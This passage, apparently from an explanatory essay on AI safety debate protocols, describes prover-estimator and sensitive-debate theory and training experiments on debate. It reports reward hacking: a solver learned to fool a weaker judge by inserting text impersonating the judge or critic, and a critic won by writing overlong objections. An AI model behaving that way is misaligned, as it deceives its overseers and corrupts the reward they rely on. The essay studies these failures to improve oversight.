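Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a protocol in which a *prover* answers the question and defends the answer. The critic, called the *estimator*, only gives probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

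1. The prover divides its argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and larger errors earn more. In the RSA example, the estimator can say that each part of the range has a 99% chance of being empty and that there is no chance that all 100 are. The two statements are consistent. To earn much, the prover would have to find the part where the estimate is badly wrong, which means locating the factor. (The actual protocol would use only a few parts per round, because the estimator's computing needs grow exponentially with the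 number of parts.)

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer nearly all the smaller claims correctly and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each smaller answer has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number for the argument.

Suppose a prover claims that 66 of 99 studies, a majority, support a drug. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 4. For an argument that needs all of its 100 steps, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

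Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate of *d* rounds:

- An honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly.

Wrong answers therefore lower the prover's payoff, and training should favour correct ones. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff depends heavily on stability. With three rounds, it is 1/256 if *ρ* is 4, but only 1/100,000,000 if *ρ* is 100.

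The limit on a dishonest prover holds even for unstable arguments. But an honest prover whose only argument is unstable will also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from a dishonest one. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where every step is usually needed, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

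Their guarantees also hold on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by building one with a procedure that needs the right answers, so it doesn't show that training would find one. Three of the researchers found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. The critic can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a claim at random, with a higher chance of picking claims that matter more. If the prover is lying about the 99 studies, at least 17 of the 66 claims of support are false, so ten random picks would include a false one about 96% of the time. In the 100-step argument, ten picks would find the flaw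 only 10% of the time.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it learns about the person's judgement only by asking for verdicts. For an argument that needs all 100 steps, that means checking a number of steps roughly in proportion to its length. Cleverer rules of debate would have to use something more than the person's verdicts to avoid this much checking.

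### What happened when models trained on debates

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. Neither role learned much. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the prover's claims often had little to do with each other. Guan and Hou write that these results don't refute the theory. They used small models and short debates, and didn't test obfuscated arguments.

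A larger experiment used a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions, either alone or after reading a critic's objections. The trained model learned to play both solver and critic.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
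|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the known answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through that training, nearly all of the solver's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

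But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words controlled this but could cut short a valid explanation. When there was no critic and the solver was asked to set out its work in numbered steps, results were worse than with the ordinary single-solver method.

When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers, it learned to recognize wrong solutions but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the right verdict. A person supervising a more knowledgeable agent could face the same problem, since the agent can recognize an error and still fail to convince the person of it.

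Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate on code, logic and mathematics helped more than a single adviser only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight should centre on learning. The experiments support this, since a protocol's guarantees are of little use if models trained on it don't learn the strategies the proofs assume.

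### What running a program adds

The claim that the refund program is right on every day from 1 to 90 is as delicate as the 100-step argument, because one wrong day makes it false. But a computer can run all 90 cases in under a second, so the shop can check them all. The owner doesn't need to read the code or follow an argument about it, and persuasion can't change what the program pays on day 30.

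Running the program doesn't supply the expected refunds, however, and it gives only limited help with several other judgements in a test pipeline.

| Judgement | What running the code provides | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule means | Nothing | What the owner intended |
| Whether the list of conditions is complete | Planted faults that the tests missed | Situations that both the program and the list leave out |
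| Why a test failed | The two values that differ | Which value follows the rule |
| Whether the tests resemble real use | Results in the test environment | How customers and live systems differ from it |
| Whether the code will be easy to maintain | Very little | What future programmers will need to change |

Brown-Cohen and Kenton make a similar point in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the study of the same name. They write that even in programming, developers want maintainable code and an agent that respects the user's intentions, and passing tests guarantees neither.

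A critic could help with some of these. Finding a missing condition may take an expert, but once a critic asks what happens on day 30, the owner can answer by reading the rule. A claim that nothing is missing is much harder to judge, because that requires ruling out every possible omission. If the critic finds nothing, the list may be complete, or the critic may lack the knowledge to find what is missing.

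The owner can decide on a five-line refund list without a critic. But an engineer approving the test plan for a processor with thousands of functions can't check every possibility, and may know less about the design than the agent that wrote the plan. Removing some known conditions from the plan would show how often the critic misses omissions of that kind, but not how often it misses kinds nobody on the team has thought of.
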